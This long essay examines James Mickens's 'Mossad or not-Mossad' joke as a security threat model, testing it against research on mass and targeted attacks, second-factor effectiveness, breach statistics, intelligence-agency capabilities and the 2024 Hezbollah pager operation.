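# Mossad or not-Mossad: dividing attackers into ordinary criminals and intelligence agencies

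## Where the split comes from and what it claims

"Mossad or not-Mossad" is a rule of thumb in computer security that sorts attackers into two groups. The first is ordinary criminals and nuisances, who have little money, skill or time to spend on any one victim. Under the rule, a good password and some common sense will stop them. The Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, stands for the second group, intelligence agencies, which get what they want whatever the victim does.

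The computer scientist James Mickens (2014) introduced the rule as a joke in *This World of Ours*, published in the January issue of *;login: logout*, a publication of the computing association USENIX. Programmers and security people have shared it since, mostly for fun and sometimes as advice about how much defense is enough.

The joke is a very short threat model, meaning a statement of what someone is protecting, from whom, and what those attackers can do. Definitions of the term differ in emphasis. Peyrin (2022), in *Introduction and Security Principles*, told Berkeley undergraduates that a threat model covers who the attacker is and what resources they have. In MIT's course on building secure systems, it means the assumptions about what the attacker can do. The security technologist Bruce Schneier (2025), in *Digital Threat Modeling Under Authoritarianism*, uses the idea more practically,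 to mean working out which measures make sense in a particular situation, given the risks, the possible defenses and what both cost.

In a research paper, a threat model defines what an attacker can do, and the system is guaranteed to hold only within those limits. For a person or a company, it is a judgment about who is likely to attack. Mickens makes fun of the threat models in research papers, but the replacement he offers is for people choosing a password.

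### What Mickens was complaining about

Mickens worked at the time in the distributed systems group of Microsoft's research lab in Redmond, mainly on web applications and storage, so he was writing about security research from a neighboring field. He complains that security researchers describe catastrophes at length but take much less interest in what people should do about them. They study how to hijack a pacemaker by radio, which endangers only the few people who have both a pacemaker and an enemy skilled in electronics, but nobody has given him the one thing he wants, "an automated way to generate strong yet memorable passwords." The standard tip, to think of a vivid image and turn it into a phrase, stops working once a person needs a different phrase for every website and has to remember which belongs where.

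Mickens writes that the villains in security papers have "fantastic (yet oddly constrained) powers," whereas real life is simpler: "Basically, you're either dealing with Mossad or not-Mossad." Against not-Mossad, a person will "probably be fine" with a good password and by not answering spam. Against the Mossad, HTTPS (the encryption between a browser and a website) gives no protection. Mickens jokes that the agency will swap the victim's phone for a phone-shaped piece of uranium, then buy the victim's belongings at the estate sale and look through the vacation photos.

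Most of the remaining pages deal with subjects other than spies. Mickens criticizes papers that begin by assuming a public-key infrastructure, a working system for establishing which cryptographic key belongs to whom. Somebody has to run that system. A large technology company could, but hackers who want everything decentralized would object. Individuals could vouch for one another's keys, but then someone would have to vouch for every link in the chain too. He also mocks information flow control, in which programmers label each variable to restrict where its contents may go. He predicts that real programmers will put the same all-purpose label on everything so that the program compiles and they can go home, and he wants researchers to study what happens then.

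This has a serious point, which people who teach security also make. Weaver (2020) put it this way in *Computer Science 161*, the opening lecture of an earlier run of the Berkeley course: "If a security system is unusable it will be unused."

The cryptographer Phillip Rogaway shares much of the complaint but draws nearly the opposite lesson. In his December 2015 essay *The Moral Character of Cryptographic Work*, he also accuses the field of whimsy and of speculative projects that do little for anyone's security. But he wants researchers to take the intelligence agency more seriously, as an adversary with an enormous budget and a large stock of zero-days (software flaws that the maker does not yet know about or has not yet fixed), and to ask what would frustrate it. His answer is to make surveillance more expensive, though he concedes that cryptography alone is a feeble response to agencies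 that buy exploits and plant moles in companies. So the two do not really disagree about whether an agency can read one chosen person's email, but Rogaway is worried about agencies reading everybody's.

### Three attackers, not two

The essay's only figure has three columns, one for each attacker, and all three attackers are after the same thing, the reader's email account.

| | Ex-partner | Organized criminals | The Mossad |
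|---|---|---|---|
| **Threat** | Breaks into the account and publishes the victim's letters to a My Little Pony fan club | Break into the account and send spam in the victim's name | Does "Mossad things" with the account |
| **Solution** | Strong passwords | Strong passwords and common sense, such as not clicking on herbal Viagra ads that install keyloggers | Magical amulets? Faking one's death and moving into a submarine? "YOU'RE STILL GONNA BE MOSSAD'ED UPON" |

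In the text, Mickens can group the ex-partner and the criminals as "not-Mossad" because the advice for dealing with them is almost the same. The famous two-way split therefore reduces three categories to two and loses some detail.

Criminals who send spam do not care whose account they use, so a modest defense is enough to make them move on to somebody easier. Berkeley's lecturers explain this with the old joke about two people and a bear, in which each person only has to outrun the other. An ex-partner will not move on, because this is a targeted attack, aimed at a chosen victim rather than sent to many people in the hope that some succumb. Weaver calls the intimate partner probably the most dangerous attacker that most people can reasonably expect to face, since a partner may have the phone in hand and already know the password. A stronger password would not have helped one of Weaver's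 colleagues, who lost a Facebook account to an ex who abused a feature that let three friends reset the password.

Attackers differ in how capable they are and whether they have picked a particular victim, which gives four combinations. Mickens's figure includes the weak attacker with a chosen victim (the ex), the weak attacker without one (the spammers) and the strong attacker with one (the Mossad). It leaves out the strong attacker without one, which is mass surveillance. That is an odd gap for January 2014, about half a year after Edward Snowden's disclosures about the US National Security Agency (NSA). Mass surveillance is also the case where the encryption that Mickens dismisses helps. Schneier writes that encryption will not keep the NSA out of a phone it has decided to enter, but that it does protect against surveillance of everyone at once.

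### The four claims inside the joke

Taken as advice, the joke comes apart into four claims:

- **A.** Basic precautions suffice against ordinary attackers.
- **B.** Nothing suffices against an intelligence agency.
- **C.** No important attacker lies between the two.
- **D.** So do the basics and stop.

Mickens commits to these claims to very different degrees. He hedges A with "probably" and puts B in capital letters. He never argues for C, but implies it with the words "either" and "or." D hardly appears in the essay. He comes closest to it at the end, where he refuses to live in fear of every trick that somebody demonstrates at a hacker conference. He demands that researchers get the basics working before they do anything else. Readers turned this into a rule about when a person or an organization may stop spending on defense.

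The list of basic precautions has also grown. Mickens mentions strong passwords and not falling for spam. People today are usually also told to use a second login factor and install software updates promptly, so A should be tested against the longer list.

D depends on A, B and C, and C matters more than its brevity suggests. Even if A and B are entirely true, stopping at the basics is a mistake if just one common type of attacker can get past the basics but would give up against better defenses.

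B can be read literally, to mean that no defense makes any difference, or economically, to mean that an agency will get in if it spends whatever it takes, which it is rarely willing to do. Zero-days support the economic reading. Weaver put the 2020 market price of an iPhone exploit chain, several flaws used in sequence to take over the device, at between $500,000 and $1.5 million. Using one risks exposing it, and the maker can fix the flaws once it learns of them. As Weaver puts it, "You don't risk exposing a $1M zero-day on a nobody." Weaver adds that a government interested in someone of middling importance will probably use the same techniques that criminals use. If that is right, a good password stops some agency attacks too, and B is too strong even without counting the agencies' failures.

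### How readers took it

In August 2015, Bruce Schneier posted the Mossad passage on his widely read blog under the title *Mickens on Security* (Schneier, 2015). He introduced it with the words "for your amusement" and gave no opinion of his own. The 55 comments on the post include most of the objections people have made since.

Within hours, a reader signing as Evan called the essay a simplified version of an argument Schneier himself had made before, and listed three problems with it. The first was that making an agency work for data limits how casually its staff can take it. The second was that the line between the two groups will blur, because people who leave intelligence work can sell their techniques to criminals and private companies. The third was that ordinary companies become targets once they hold data that a government wants. The second problem is a direct objection to C and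 a prediction that anyone can check.

Other readers raised specific cases. One asked which group included the Impact Team, the hackers who had just exposed the customers of Ashley Madison, a dating site for people seeking affairs. Another named the breaches at Sony and Target, where people suffered because companies they had trusted with their data had weak security. These examples count against A as well as C, because a customer's strong password doesn't protect a company's database. A reader called GNUtoo proposed extra categories, "Half-Mossad" and "Near-Mossad," and pointed out that Snowden was still alive. The point about Snowden is weaker than it looks, because a person can stay alive without managing to keep an email account private.

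Defenders of Mickens's essay mostly said that it was a joke. One compared complaints about its seriousness to faulting Jonathan Swift's *A Modest Proposal* on its economics. A critic replied that Swift's satire works because Swift was right about the Irish poor, and that Mickens was wrong about attackers. The critic also thought the essay encouraged passivity, an attitude that the cryptographer Matthew Green later attacked as "security nihilism".

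The essay has been posted repeatedly on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. In an older thread, *This World of Ours*, a commenter says people post it "annually basically." It appeared again in October 2025 under its punchline, "If Your Adversary Is the Mossad," instead of its own title, which suggests how separated the joke has become from the argument about research. A copy of the discussion on the site frontpage shows 88 comments after three hours.

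Some of those commenters take the split seriously. One restates it as the rule that a person need not be unhackable, only too unimportant for anyone to waste a new technique on. Another, who had read a lot of academic cryptography around 2014, says that the humor hides real insight, and marvels at the phone made of uranium in light of the September 2024 attack in which booby-trapped pagers exploded on members of Hezbollah. Others call the split a false dichotomy. One writes that political activists have to think about both police searching their laptops and burglars taking the office server. Another allows that the joke might persuade somebody to drop a terrible password, but considers the rest a fairy tale. A further commenter writes "Expect to lose in highly surprising ways" when comparing a fight against Israel to one against a malevolent artificial general intelligence.

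Most of the visible evidence that people use the split seriously comes from comments like these, many of them pseudonymous. They show that some programmers find the split helpful, but they are weak evidence that any organization bases its defenses on it.

Practitioners who set out their own threat models in detail tend to keep only part of the Mossad/not-Mossad split. In *This Is The End*, a lecture on personal security, Weaver (2022) starts with the "generic opportunist," against whom a password manager and an encrypted disk are enough, and more or less gives up on aggressive states and the US government, much as Mickens would. Between these Weaver puts a "lazy nation state," which will spend some effort on a mildly prominent academic but nothing extraordinary. For trips to risky countries, Weaver's answer is a cheap spare iPhone with temporary accounts, so that whoever seizes or hacks it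 gets very little. This precaution goes well beyond a good password but is much easier than moving into a submarine, Mickens's joke remedy.

Ten years after sharing the joke, Schneier grants that if the NSA wants access to someone's phone, "it can get it." He still tells readers to use the encrypted messaging app Signal, turn on disk encryption and consider clearing their devices before crossing a border, because even the NSA "can target only so many people."

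## How well basic precautions stop ordinary attackers

A good economic argument supports claim A, that basic precautions suffice against ordinary attackers. In *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, Herley (2016) pointed out that most people cannot be facing the attacker of the traditional threat model, who keeps trying until something works, so that the defender has to block every possible attack. The internet had about two billion users, so even two million attackers would have a thousand users each. Most users ignore most security advice and still escape regular harm, which would be hard to explain if every gap led to a break-in. Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, thinks they escape because attacks cost money.

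### Why mass attackers give up

An attacker who wants money needs the expected gain from an attempt to exceed its cost:

p × v > c

Suppose a victim is worth $100 to an attacker and each attempt costs five cents. The attack is profitable only if more than 0.05% of attempts succeed. If 0.2% succeed, a million attempts cost $50,000 and find 2,000 victims worth a total of $200,000. A defense that blocks 99% of those attempts cuts the success rate to 0.002%, so the same $50,000 finds 20 victims worth a total of $2,000. Blocking slightly more than 75% would be enough to make the attack unprofitable.

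This calculation assumes that everybody has the defense. If only a few people have it, the attacker still profits from everyone else and keeps going. Those few are still fairly safe, because most attempts on them fail and attackers have little reason to find a way around a defense that hardly anyone uses. That reason should grow as the defense becomes common.

Now suppose that v is $1 million and c is $10,000. The attack pays whenever p is above 1%, and $10,000 is enough to research the victim, make some phone calls and try another approach if the first fails. The 99% figure no longer means much, because it measures how the defense performs against attackers who spend five cents and move on.

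Few people are worth that kind of effort. Herley calls an attack scalable if attacking twice as many people costs very little more. Spam and ordinary phishing (messages that trick people into typing their passwords into fake websites) are scalable, but attacks that take work on each victim are not. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) notes that knowing a dog's name may occasionally get an attacker into a bank account, but learning the names of a million people's dogs costs far more than the information is worth.

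Targeted attackers also have to work out whom to target. Herley calculated that if one person in 10,000 is worth attacking and the attacker needs one success in every 20 attempts, the attacker has to find a visible sign that is 500 times as common among worthwhile victims as among everyone else. Herley similarly concluded in an earlier paper, *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, that targeted attackers need victims whose value is easy to see and far above average.

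Attackers also have to turn access into money, which is hard. Banks can reverse most fraudulent transfers, so thieves recruit "money mules" to receive the stolen money and forward it by an irreversible method. A mule can make one or two transfers before the bank notices. According to Herley, the shortage of mules limits this kind of theft much more than any shortage of passwords.

Ransomware, in which criminals lock up or steal a victim's data and demand payment, gets around that bottleneck because the victim pays the criminals directly. Herley mentioned it only briefly, as one possible strategy, but it was involved in 48% of the breaches in the *2026 DBIR*, Verizon's annual study of data breaches. Although 69% of the ransomware victims in its data refused to pay, the median payment was $139,875. A gang hoping for that much can afford to spend far more than five cents on attacking a company,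 so the argument that attackers give up easily is stronger for individuals than for businesses.

There is also direct evidence that mass attackers avoid effort. *The Work‐Averse Cyberattacker Model* (Allodi, Massacci and Williams, 2021) starts from the fact that writing a new exploit takes a lot of work upfront, while reusing an old one takes little. It predicts that mass attackers will use just one flaw per version of a program, prefer flaws that are easy to exploit, and be slow to adopt new ones. Records of two million attack signatures from the security company Symantec supported these predictions. The paper also cites earlier findings that web attacks concentrated on about 100 of the 50,000 flaws in public databases. The data are fairly old, with examples involving flaws from 2003 to 2009, so they are better evidence about attackers' incentives than about how quickly criminals act today.

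All of this concerns attackers who want money and have to get in from outside. It doesn't cover abusive partners or insiders, who often already have access.

### What a second login factor blocks

The best measurements of basic precautions concern the second login factor, and Google published the most detailed ones. When a login looks suspicious, Google asks for additional proof of identity, even from users who never signed up for a second factor. *Evaluating Login Challenges as a Defense Against Account Takeover* (Doerfler, Marincenko et al., 2019) examines how hijackers fared against these challenges between February and May 2018. The sample included 300,000 challenges to automated bots, 50,867 to phishers, and 453 to attackers who had targeted 214 particular accounts. The researchers counted a challenge as a success whenever the attacker failed to pass it, including when the attacker left.

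| Challenge | Bots | Bulk phishing | Targeted attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code by text message | 100% | 96% | 76% (±6) |
| Prompt on the user's phone | 100% | 99% | 90% (±9) |
| Security key | 100% (±25) | 100% (±28) | Blocked both of 2 attacks |
| Stating the account's recovery phone number | 100% (±16) | 26% | 50% (±20) |
| Stating the last login location | 100% (±28) | 10% (±2) | Too few cases |

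The margins are in percentage points, and the table leaves out those of one point or less.

A text-message code failed against 4% of phishing attempts and 24% of targeted attacks. The code works for whoever types it in, so a fake login page can ask the victim for it and pass it to the real site before it expires. A phone prompt does better, probably because it shows the location and type of device behind the login, which gives the victim a chance to notice that something is wrong. A security key, a small device that the user plugs in or taps, checks which website is requesting the login and does not give a fake site a response that works on the real one.

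The security key's perfect record is based on very few cases, as the wide margins show. A stronger reason to trust it is that its design removes the step where the victim can be fooled. The 100% figures for bots probably slightly overstate how well the defenses work, since Doerfler and colleagues note that some bots may only have been checking whether a password worked. The questions in the last two rows offer little protection against phishing, because a fake page can ask them too.

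Even an enemy with no technical skill can hire someone to carry out a targeted attack of this kind. *New research* (Thomas and Moscicki, 2019), a summary on Google's security blog, describes criminal groups that offer to break into a single account for about $750. The groups send emails posing as relatives, colleagues or officials, and may keep trying for more than a month. Thomas and Moscicki estimated that only one user in a million faces this level of risk. That supports claim A for nearly everybody, but at that price anyone with an angry business rival could be targeted.

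Microsoft's figures cover business accounts, which are usually worth more to criminals than personal ones. For *How effective is multifactor authentication at deterring cyberattacks?* (2023), Meyer, Burt and colleagues started with accounts that Microsoft had flagged for suspicious activity between April and September 2022. Specialists reviewed a sample of the logs to determine which accounts intruders had entered. The researchers then extrapolated from these confirmed cases to the whole population of accounts, with a method epidemiologists use for underreported events. They estimated that intruders had entered 1.0071% of accounts without a second factor and 0.0079% of accounts with one, a reduction of 99.22%.

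The study was observational, and organizations that turn on a second factor probably take better care of their accounts in other ways too. In a second part of the study, which helps with this problem, Meyer and colleagues looked at accounts whose passwords had leaked. They found 7,861 with a second factor where attackers had definitely tried to use the password. The second factor stopped 98.6% of those attacks. Text-message codes failed 1.66% of the time and Microsoft's own login app just under 1%. So the 99% in the worked example above is close to what a second factor achieves against common attacks, at least when attackers already have the password and have to go through the login page.

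### What replaced the good password

In both studies, the second factor protected accounts after the password had already failed. A password that is hard to guess gives no protection if its owner types it into a fake page. NIST, the US government's standards institute, says in its current guidelines, "Passwords are not phishing-resistant."

The guidelines also drop much of the old advice about passwords. NIST's *Authentication and Authenticator Management*, which covers logins to government systems, bars sites from requiring a mixture of letters, digits and symbols or making people change their passwords on a schedule. Sites must reject passwords on a list of common or compromised ones, and force a change if there is evidence that someone has stolen a password. A password used with a second factor must have at least eight characters. The 2025 edition raised the minimum for a password used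 alone from eight characters to 15, according to a comparison by Rolling Thunder Security.

The same comparison lists two changes that matter more than password length. Text-message codes remain acceptable for many purposes, but NIST does not count them as phishing-resistant. The guidelines also now recognize passkeys that people can sync between their devices. A passkey is a cryptographic key that a phone or computer stores and uses only with the website it belongs to, so it works much like a security key but needs no separate device. Mickens had asked for strong passwords that people could remember, but people who use a passkey have no password to remember or to type into the wrong site.

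### Stolen login sessions

Even a passkey protects an account only at login. The website then gives the browser a token, a piece of data that keeps the user logged in. Anyone who copies it can often use the account without a password or second factor. Google's block rates exclude this kind of theft because the thief never faces a login challenge.

Criminals steal tokens and saved passwords with infostealers, malicious programs that find them on a computer and send them off. SpyCloud's *Top takeaways from the 2026 Verizon Data Breach Investigations Report* highlights Verizon's finding that 73% of ransomware victims had an infostealer infection or a password leak in the preceding year. For half of those victims, the infection or leak came within 95 days of the attack. SpyCloud sells protection against this problem. The link is plausible, but 73% is not the share of attacks that the leaks caused,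 and the figure needs a comparison with companies that ransomware gangs didn't attack. Small organizations in the data had a median of seven leaks a year, so many companies that were never attacked have probably had leaks too.

Updating software promptly and being careful about what one installs make an infostealer infection less likely. But a second factor offers much less protection once the malware is on the machine.

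### How intruders get into companies

Verizon's data cover more than 22,000 breaches between November 2024 and October 2025. Organized criminals were behind most breaches by outsiders, while state-affiliated attackers appeared in close to 15%. Attackers most often got in through a software flaw (31%), followed by phishing (16%) and stolen passwords or other credentials (13%). Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) notes that this was the first time in the study's 19 years that credentials did not rank first.

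Part of that fall occurred because Verizon began counting pretexting as a separate way in. In pretexting, the attacker builds trust with an invented story, often over the phone. Without this change, credentials would have stood at 16%, still down from 22% a year earlier. They also remain the most common element across whole attacks, rather than just the first step, with a role in 39% of breaches.

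These statistics count only successful attacks, so they can't show how many attempts the basics stopped, but they do show which basics people fail to carry out. Prompt updating, for example, is easy on a phone that updates itself but very hard in a large organization. The US government keeps a list of flaws that attackers are known to exploit. Verizon found that organizations fully fixed only 26% of the listed flaws they had in 2025, down from 38% the year before, and that the median time to do so was 43 days. The median organization also had more listed flaws to fix, 16 compared with 11 a year earlier.

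Most of the flaws involved are old. Of the flaws that attackers exploit almost every day, 80% entered the public database before 2024. This is consistent with attackers avoiding work, and it suggests that updates would prevent many break-ins if companies could install them in time. But even in the best years, 60% to 70% of the listed flaws were still unfixed a week after organizations detected them. Claim A is true of the few companies that keep everything updated.

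Another problem for claim A is that someone other than the person at risk may have to take the precautions. Suppliers or their products played a part in 48% of breaches, up from 30% the year before. In one campaign, attackers stole the tokens that connected a sales tool called Salesloft Drift to its customers' accounts at Salesforce, which stores companies' customer records. They then used the tokens to copy data from those accounts. The attack didn't require anyone at those companies to click on anything, and stronger passwords on their accounts wouldn't have stopped it.

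The 48% overstates how often this happens, because Verizon includes break-ins through flaws in purchased software, which the buyer could sometimes have patched. Verizon also traces many of the year's well-known supplier breaches to a missing second factor, login keys that nobody had replaced, or accounts with more access than they needed. Basic precautions would often have stopped these breaches, but someone else had to take them. For an individual, the most useful precaution is a different password for every site, so that a thief who steals one company's password database can't use it to get into the person's other accounts.

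### Attention and defaults

Mickens's complaint about pacemakers has a practical side, since worrying about exotic attackers takes time away from dealing with common ones. Elze (2026) made this case in *Mythos, Memory Loss, and the Part InfoSec Keeps Missing*, when security people were talking about little besides Mythos, an Anthropic AI model that is very good at finding software flaws. Elze, who writes for the security consultancy TrustedSec, accepts that the model is a real advance and makes slow patching more dangerous, but thinks most organizations are compromised because of stolen passwords, phishing, known flaws and networks that let an intruder move around freely.

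Users have even less attention to spare than security teams do. In *The Value of User-Visible Internet Cryptography*, Brooke and Paige (2018) recount Herley's 2009 argument that people are often rational to ignore security advice, because the effort of following it outweighs the harm it prevents. On that view, each extra warning about spies makes users slightly less likely to act on the warning about phishing.

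However, a defense built into the product takes none of the user's attention. Elze's own history of the field supports this. Operating systems began to ship with firewalls turned on, browsers dropped the plugins that criminals had exploited for years, and payment cards got chips, which made stolen card numbers less useful in shops. Each time, the old attack became unprofitable, though attackers moved on to something else. Herley gives the example of address space layout randomization, in which the operating system shuffles where a program keeps things in memory. An attack that would have worked on every machine then needs extra work on each one, which raises c for everybody at once. Such measures can also hinder advanced attackers, so the same measure can protect people from both groups.

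I think the reply is mostly right about users, but it is a stretch to say that defaults cost them nothing.

Thomas and Moscicki report that when Google tried challenges on ordinary logins, 38% of users did not have their phone with them and 34% could not recall their backup email address. But Doerfler and colleagues found that over 97% of users reached their accounts soon after seeing a challenge, compared with about 96% of those who faced only a password.

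## What intelligence agencies can do and what limits them

A login challenge only hinders attackers who have to log in. An intelligence agency can often reach the same data in other ways, which is the best argument for claim B, that no defense is enough against such an agency.

### What an agency has that criminals lack

Much of what the public knows about the leading agencies comes from documents that Snowden, then an NSA system administrator, gave to journalists in 2013. *Who Is the Opponent?*, a chapter by the security engineer Ross Anderson in a 2020 textbook, reviews them. One advantage these agencies have is legal cover. Under a program called Prism, an NSA analyst who wanted a foreigner's Gmail only had to click to confirm that they believed the person was not American, and the mail arrived through the FBI's wiretapping channel. A strong password and a second factor didn't help, because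 the provider handed over the messages. Yahoo challenged the program in court and lost.

Agencies also collect data from the network itself. GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, tapped 200 transatlantic fibers in Cornwall and could collect from 46 of them at a time. It had access to about a quarter of the internet's backbone, partly because modern cables follow the routes of nineteenth-century telegraph lines. A joint NSA and CIA unit intercepts routers being shipped out of the United States, adds surveillance implants, closes the boxes with factory seals and sends them on to customers. The unit also recruits moles and hides antennas near the roofs of embassies.

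Intelligence agencies can also use zero-days. The United States and Israel built Stuxnet, a worm that damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant. It used four zero-days and two stolen certificates that made the software look legitimate, and it apparently reached the plant's isolated computers on USB drives.

An agency can combine these methods. In 2010 and 2011, GCHQ searched its intercepted data for key technicians at Belgacom, Belgium's main phone company, and picked three. It took over their computers when they visited sites like LinkedIn, then used their access to install malware on dozens of servers. This gave it a way into the European Commission's phone system. Belgacom worked out what had happened in 2013, but nobody was charged, an outcome few criminal gangs can count on. Europol, whose head was British, refused to help the investigation, and Belgian prosecutors never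 had enough evidence.

Public figures on the scale of state hacking are old and patchy. The research organization RAND (2024) collected several for a study of how to protect AI models from theft. US spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011 and planned to place millions of implants. The Pentagon had at least $3.7 billion for cyber operations in 2020, plus $2.6 billion for training. Christopher Wray, then FBI director, implied that China had more than 175,000 hackers. North Korea allegedly spends $400 million to $800 million of its military budget on hacking. These figures measure effort and are little help in estimating how often attacks succeed.

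RAND also interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways to steal a model. Only eight of these were probably feasible for its two highest grades of attacker but not for any lower grade. The experts disagreed much more about what top agencies can do than about what criminals can do, especially about whether agencies have large numbers of zero-days.

### The exploding pagers

In Mickens's joke, the Mossad replaces the victim's phone with a piece of uranium. The closest real counterpart came in September 2024, when pagers and walkie-talkies that the Mossad had secretly sold to Hezbollah, the Lebanese militia and political party, exploded across Lebanon and Syria. Two of the fullest accounts are an investigation by The Washington Post (2024) and CBS News' *Israel's spy agency, Mossad, spent years orchestrating Hezbollah walkie-talkie, pager plots*, which draws on interviews with two retired agents.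 Both rely heavily on Israeli insiders, who had reason to make the operation sound flawless.

The Mossad began getting the walkie-talkies into Lebanon in 2015. Their batteries contained explosives, but for nine years Israel used the devices only to listen in. Hezbollah bought more than 16,000 of them, and the Mossad was careful not to set the price suspiciously low.

Hezbollah's soldiers wore the walkie-talkies only in combat vests, so in 2022 the Mossad began developing a pager that people would carry all the time. Hezbollah's leaders feared that Israel could track and tap cellphones, and they were already buying pagers from Gold Apollo, a Taiwanese company. The Mossad set up shell companies, including one in Hungary, and licensed the Gold Apollo brand. According to a New York Times report that Dawn carried, the Hungarian company made ordinary pagers for ordinary customers and made Hezbollah's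 separately. Hezbollah's pagers had to be bulkier to fit the explosive, so the Mossad posted fake advertisements and testimonials praising their long battery life. A saleswoman whom Hezbollah already trusted offered the group the pagers. Neither she nor Gold Apollo knew that the Mossad was behind the offer.

Mossad director David Barnea later said that the first 500 booby-trapped pagers reached Lebanon a few weeks before the Gaza war began in October 2023, according to Naharnet's *Israel spy chief says pager bombs 'turned the tables' on Hezbollah*. The agency waited until more were in use. On September 17, 2024, thousands of pagers beeped and showed a message that took two buttons to open, so that users would hold the device with both hands. Within a minute, a remote command detonated any that nobody had answered. Booby-trapped walkie-talkies exploded the next day.

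Lebanon's health ministry counted 12 dead and more than 2,750 wounded on the first day, and 30 dead and more than 750 wounded on the second, according to The New Arab. CBS News gives a lower total of about 30 dead.

The Mossad chose its buyers narrowly and quoted other customers a high price to put them off. It also tested charges on dummies to find an amount of explosive that would injure the person holding the pager but not someone standing next to them. Hezbollah acknowledges that most of the dead and wounded were its fighters or other personnel (Mroue and El Deeb, 2025, *Survivors of Israel's pager attack on Hezbollah last year struggle to recover*).

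The Mossad controlled who bought the pagers, but it could not control who picked them up. Mroue and El Deeb met a 12-year-old boy who had lost an eye and the tips of two fingers when his father's pager exploded. Two children were among the dead on the first day. Human rights groups call the attack indiscriminate because Israel could hardly have known who was holding each device. Israeli officials reject that charge. People like the boy were hurt even though they were of no interest to the Mossad, and neither a password nor common sense would have protected them.

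Hezbollah bought pagers because it was wary of phones, and the Mossad exploited that purchase. The pagers still gave Hezbollah some of the protection it wanted. One of the retired agents told CBS News that there is almost no way to tap a device as simple as a pager, and the rigged ones could neither eavesdrop nor track anyone.

### Three readings of "nothing stops them"

People who say that nothing stops an intelligence agency could mean any of three things:

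- No defense can rule out the agency's success.
- No defense can make its success less likely.
- Trying to defend oneself is pointless.

The pager operation is good evidence that success is always possible. Israeli officials told The Washington Post that they believed Hezbollah had taken some pagers apart and perhaps X-rayed them, without finding the explosive.

Even if an intelligence agency always has some chance of success, defenses can lower that chance, for example from 90% to 10%. Complicated operations can also fail at many points. A commentary from the Hudson Institute describes the pager plot as at least four operations in one: mapping Hezbollah's suppliers, building a tiny but powerful charge, becoming a supplier, and setting off the devices together. A failure in any of them would have ruined the plot.

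Suppose a plan has four steps, each with an independent 80% chance of working. The whole plan then works about 41% of the time (0.8⁴). A defense that cuts one step's chance to 40% lowers the total to about 20%. An agency can try again by another route, but two such attempts give it a 37% chance of succeeding at least once, compared with 65% without the defense.

Hezbollah's checks affected the real operation, but too late for most of the people carrying pagers. In Ynetnews' *Iran was set to scan Hezbollah pagers*, Israeli Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu says that Israel acted three weeks early, before its military was ready, after learning that Hezbollah had sent three pagers to Iran for scanning. Israel also bombed a scanner that Iran meant to send to Lebanon. The Times of Israel's *NYT account reveals why Israel feared Hezbollah pager operation was compromised* gives slightly different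 dates but also describes officials facing a choice to "use it or lose it."

A Hezbollah official told Mroue and El Deeb that the group had ordered 15,000 pagers, that 8,000 had arrived, and that nearly half had gone to members. Israeli accounts put the number in use at about 5,000. If the Mossad had been able to wait, many more people might have been carrying the pagers. An analyst who spoke to Hezbollah members told Fortune (2024) that many of the pagers never went off.

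Whether defending against an intelligence agency is pointless depends on costs as well as odds. If a successful attack would cost a company $10 million, a defense that lowers the chance of success from 90% to 80% is worth up to $1 million, even though the agency will probably still get in. A defense can also be worth having if it leaves the odds unchanged but helps the victim notice the intruder sooner or limits what the intruder can take.

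The Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets technical standards for the internet, took this view of mass surveillance four months after Mickens's essay appeared. In *Pervasive Monitoring Is an Attack*, Farrell and Tschofenig (2014) wrote that mitigation can make an attack more expensive, force a secret attacker into the open or make detection more likely, even if it does not prevent the attack completely.

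For most people, elaborate defenses against the Mossad are a waste of effort because the Mossad is very unlikely to come after them. This would be true even if the defenses worked well. The same argument doesn't apply to someone an agency has reason to target.

### Breaches of the agencies themselves

The best evidence for a strong version of claim B is that the agencies have failed to protect their own secrets. Snowden smuggled more than 50,000 classified documents out of an NSA facility on a memory stick. In 2016 and 2017, the Shadow Brokers, which Anderson says people believe to be Russian military intelligence, published NSA hacking tools that other states later reused. WikiLeaks published manuals for the CIA's tools in 2017. In 2011, China hacked the system that the CIA used to communicate with its agents and executed about 30 of them.

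If the NSA and the CIA can't reliably stop intruders and leakers, no ordinary company should expect to. This is about as strong as evidence can be that a successful attack is always possible. It is weaker evidence that defenses make no difference, because the agencies are among the most valuable targets in the world, their rivals put great effort into attacking them, and nobody knows how many more secrets they would have lost with worse security. Snowden was also an insider, so his case is little evidence of how well the NSA keeps outsiders out.

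The public record is skewed in both directions. Failed attacks rarely make the news, so agencies look harder to stop than they are. But many national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public.

### Staff, priorities and exposure

In 2012, according to Anderson, 550 British and American analysts were working on GCHQ's cable taps, which took in 600 million "telephone events" a day. That is about 1.1 million events per analyst per day, so software has to discard nearly all of them. One of the NSA's main search systems kept message content for only three to five days unless an analyst had asked for it. Breaking into a well-defended organization takes much more attention, because a dedicated team has to adapt its research to that target. RAND concludes that even the most advanced states rarely mount operations at this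 highest level.

Governments also hold back for political reasons. The Washington Post reports that the Mossad had known for years where Hezbollah leader Hassan Nasrallah was, but Israel didn't kill him because it expected an all-out war to follow. Some senior military officials had similar worries about setting off the pagers.

These limits protect people who have nothing an agency wants and can't lead it to anyone who does. But a person's job can make them a target. The Belgacom technicians mattered only because they had access to the network. GCHQ and the NSA likewise identified and phished system administrators at Gemalto, the largest maker of SIM cards, to get keys protecting the traffic of hundreds of millions of phones.

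Using a method also risks losing it. "We can't use the pagers again because we already did that," one of the retired Mossad agents told CBS News, adding that the agency had already moved on to something else. Exposing one tool can also expose others. After Stuxnet came to light in 2010, researchers found two related spying programs, Flame and Duqu, that shared some of its code and techniques. This was a setback, but the work continued, and later analysis traced the same family of malware up to 2016.

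### Why one more victim can be cheap

An intelligence agency that already has the tools, staff and infrastructure pays only the marginal cost of another attack, which is far below the full cost of developing the capability. RAND therefore warns that analysts can be misled about states when they judge a defense by what it would cost to break, for example $500,000 to buy or develop a way into the Chrome browser. Analysts often use this measure.

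Suppose an agency spends $50 million on a system and $2,000 of staff time on each target. With 10,000 targets, the average cost is $7,000 per target. But the $50 million is already spent when the agency considers adding one more person, so the c in p × v > c is only $2,000. The agency may therefore easily justify using the system on people who would never have been valuable enough to build it for.

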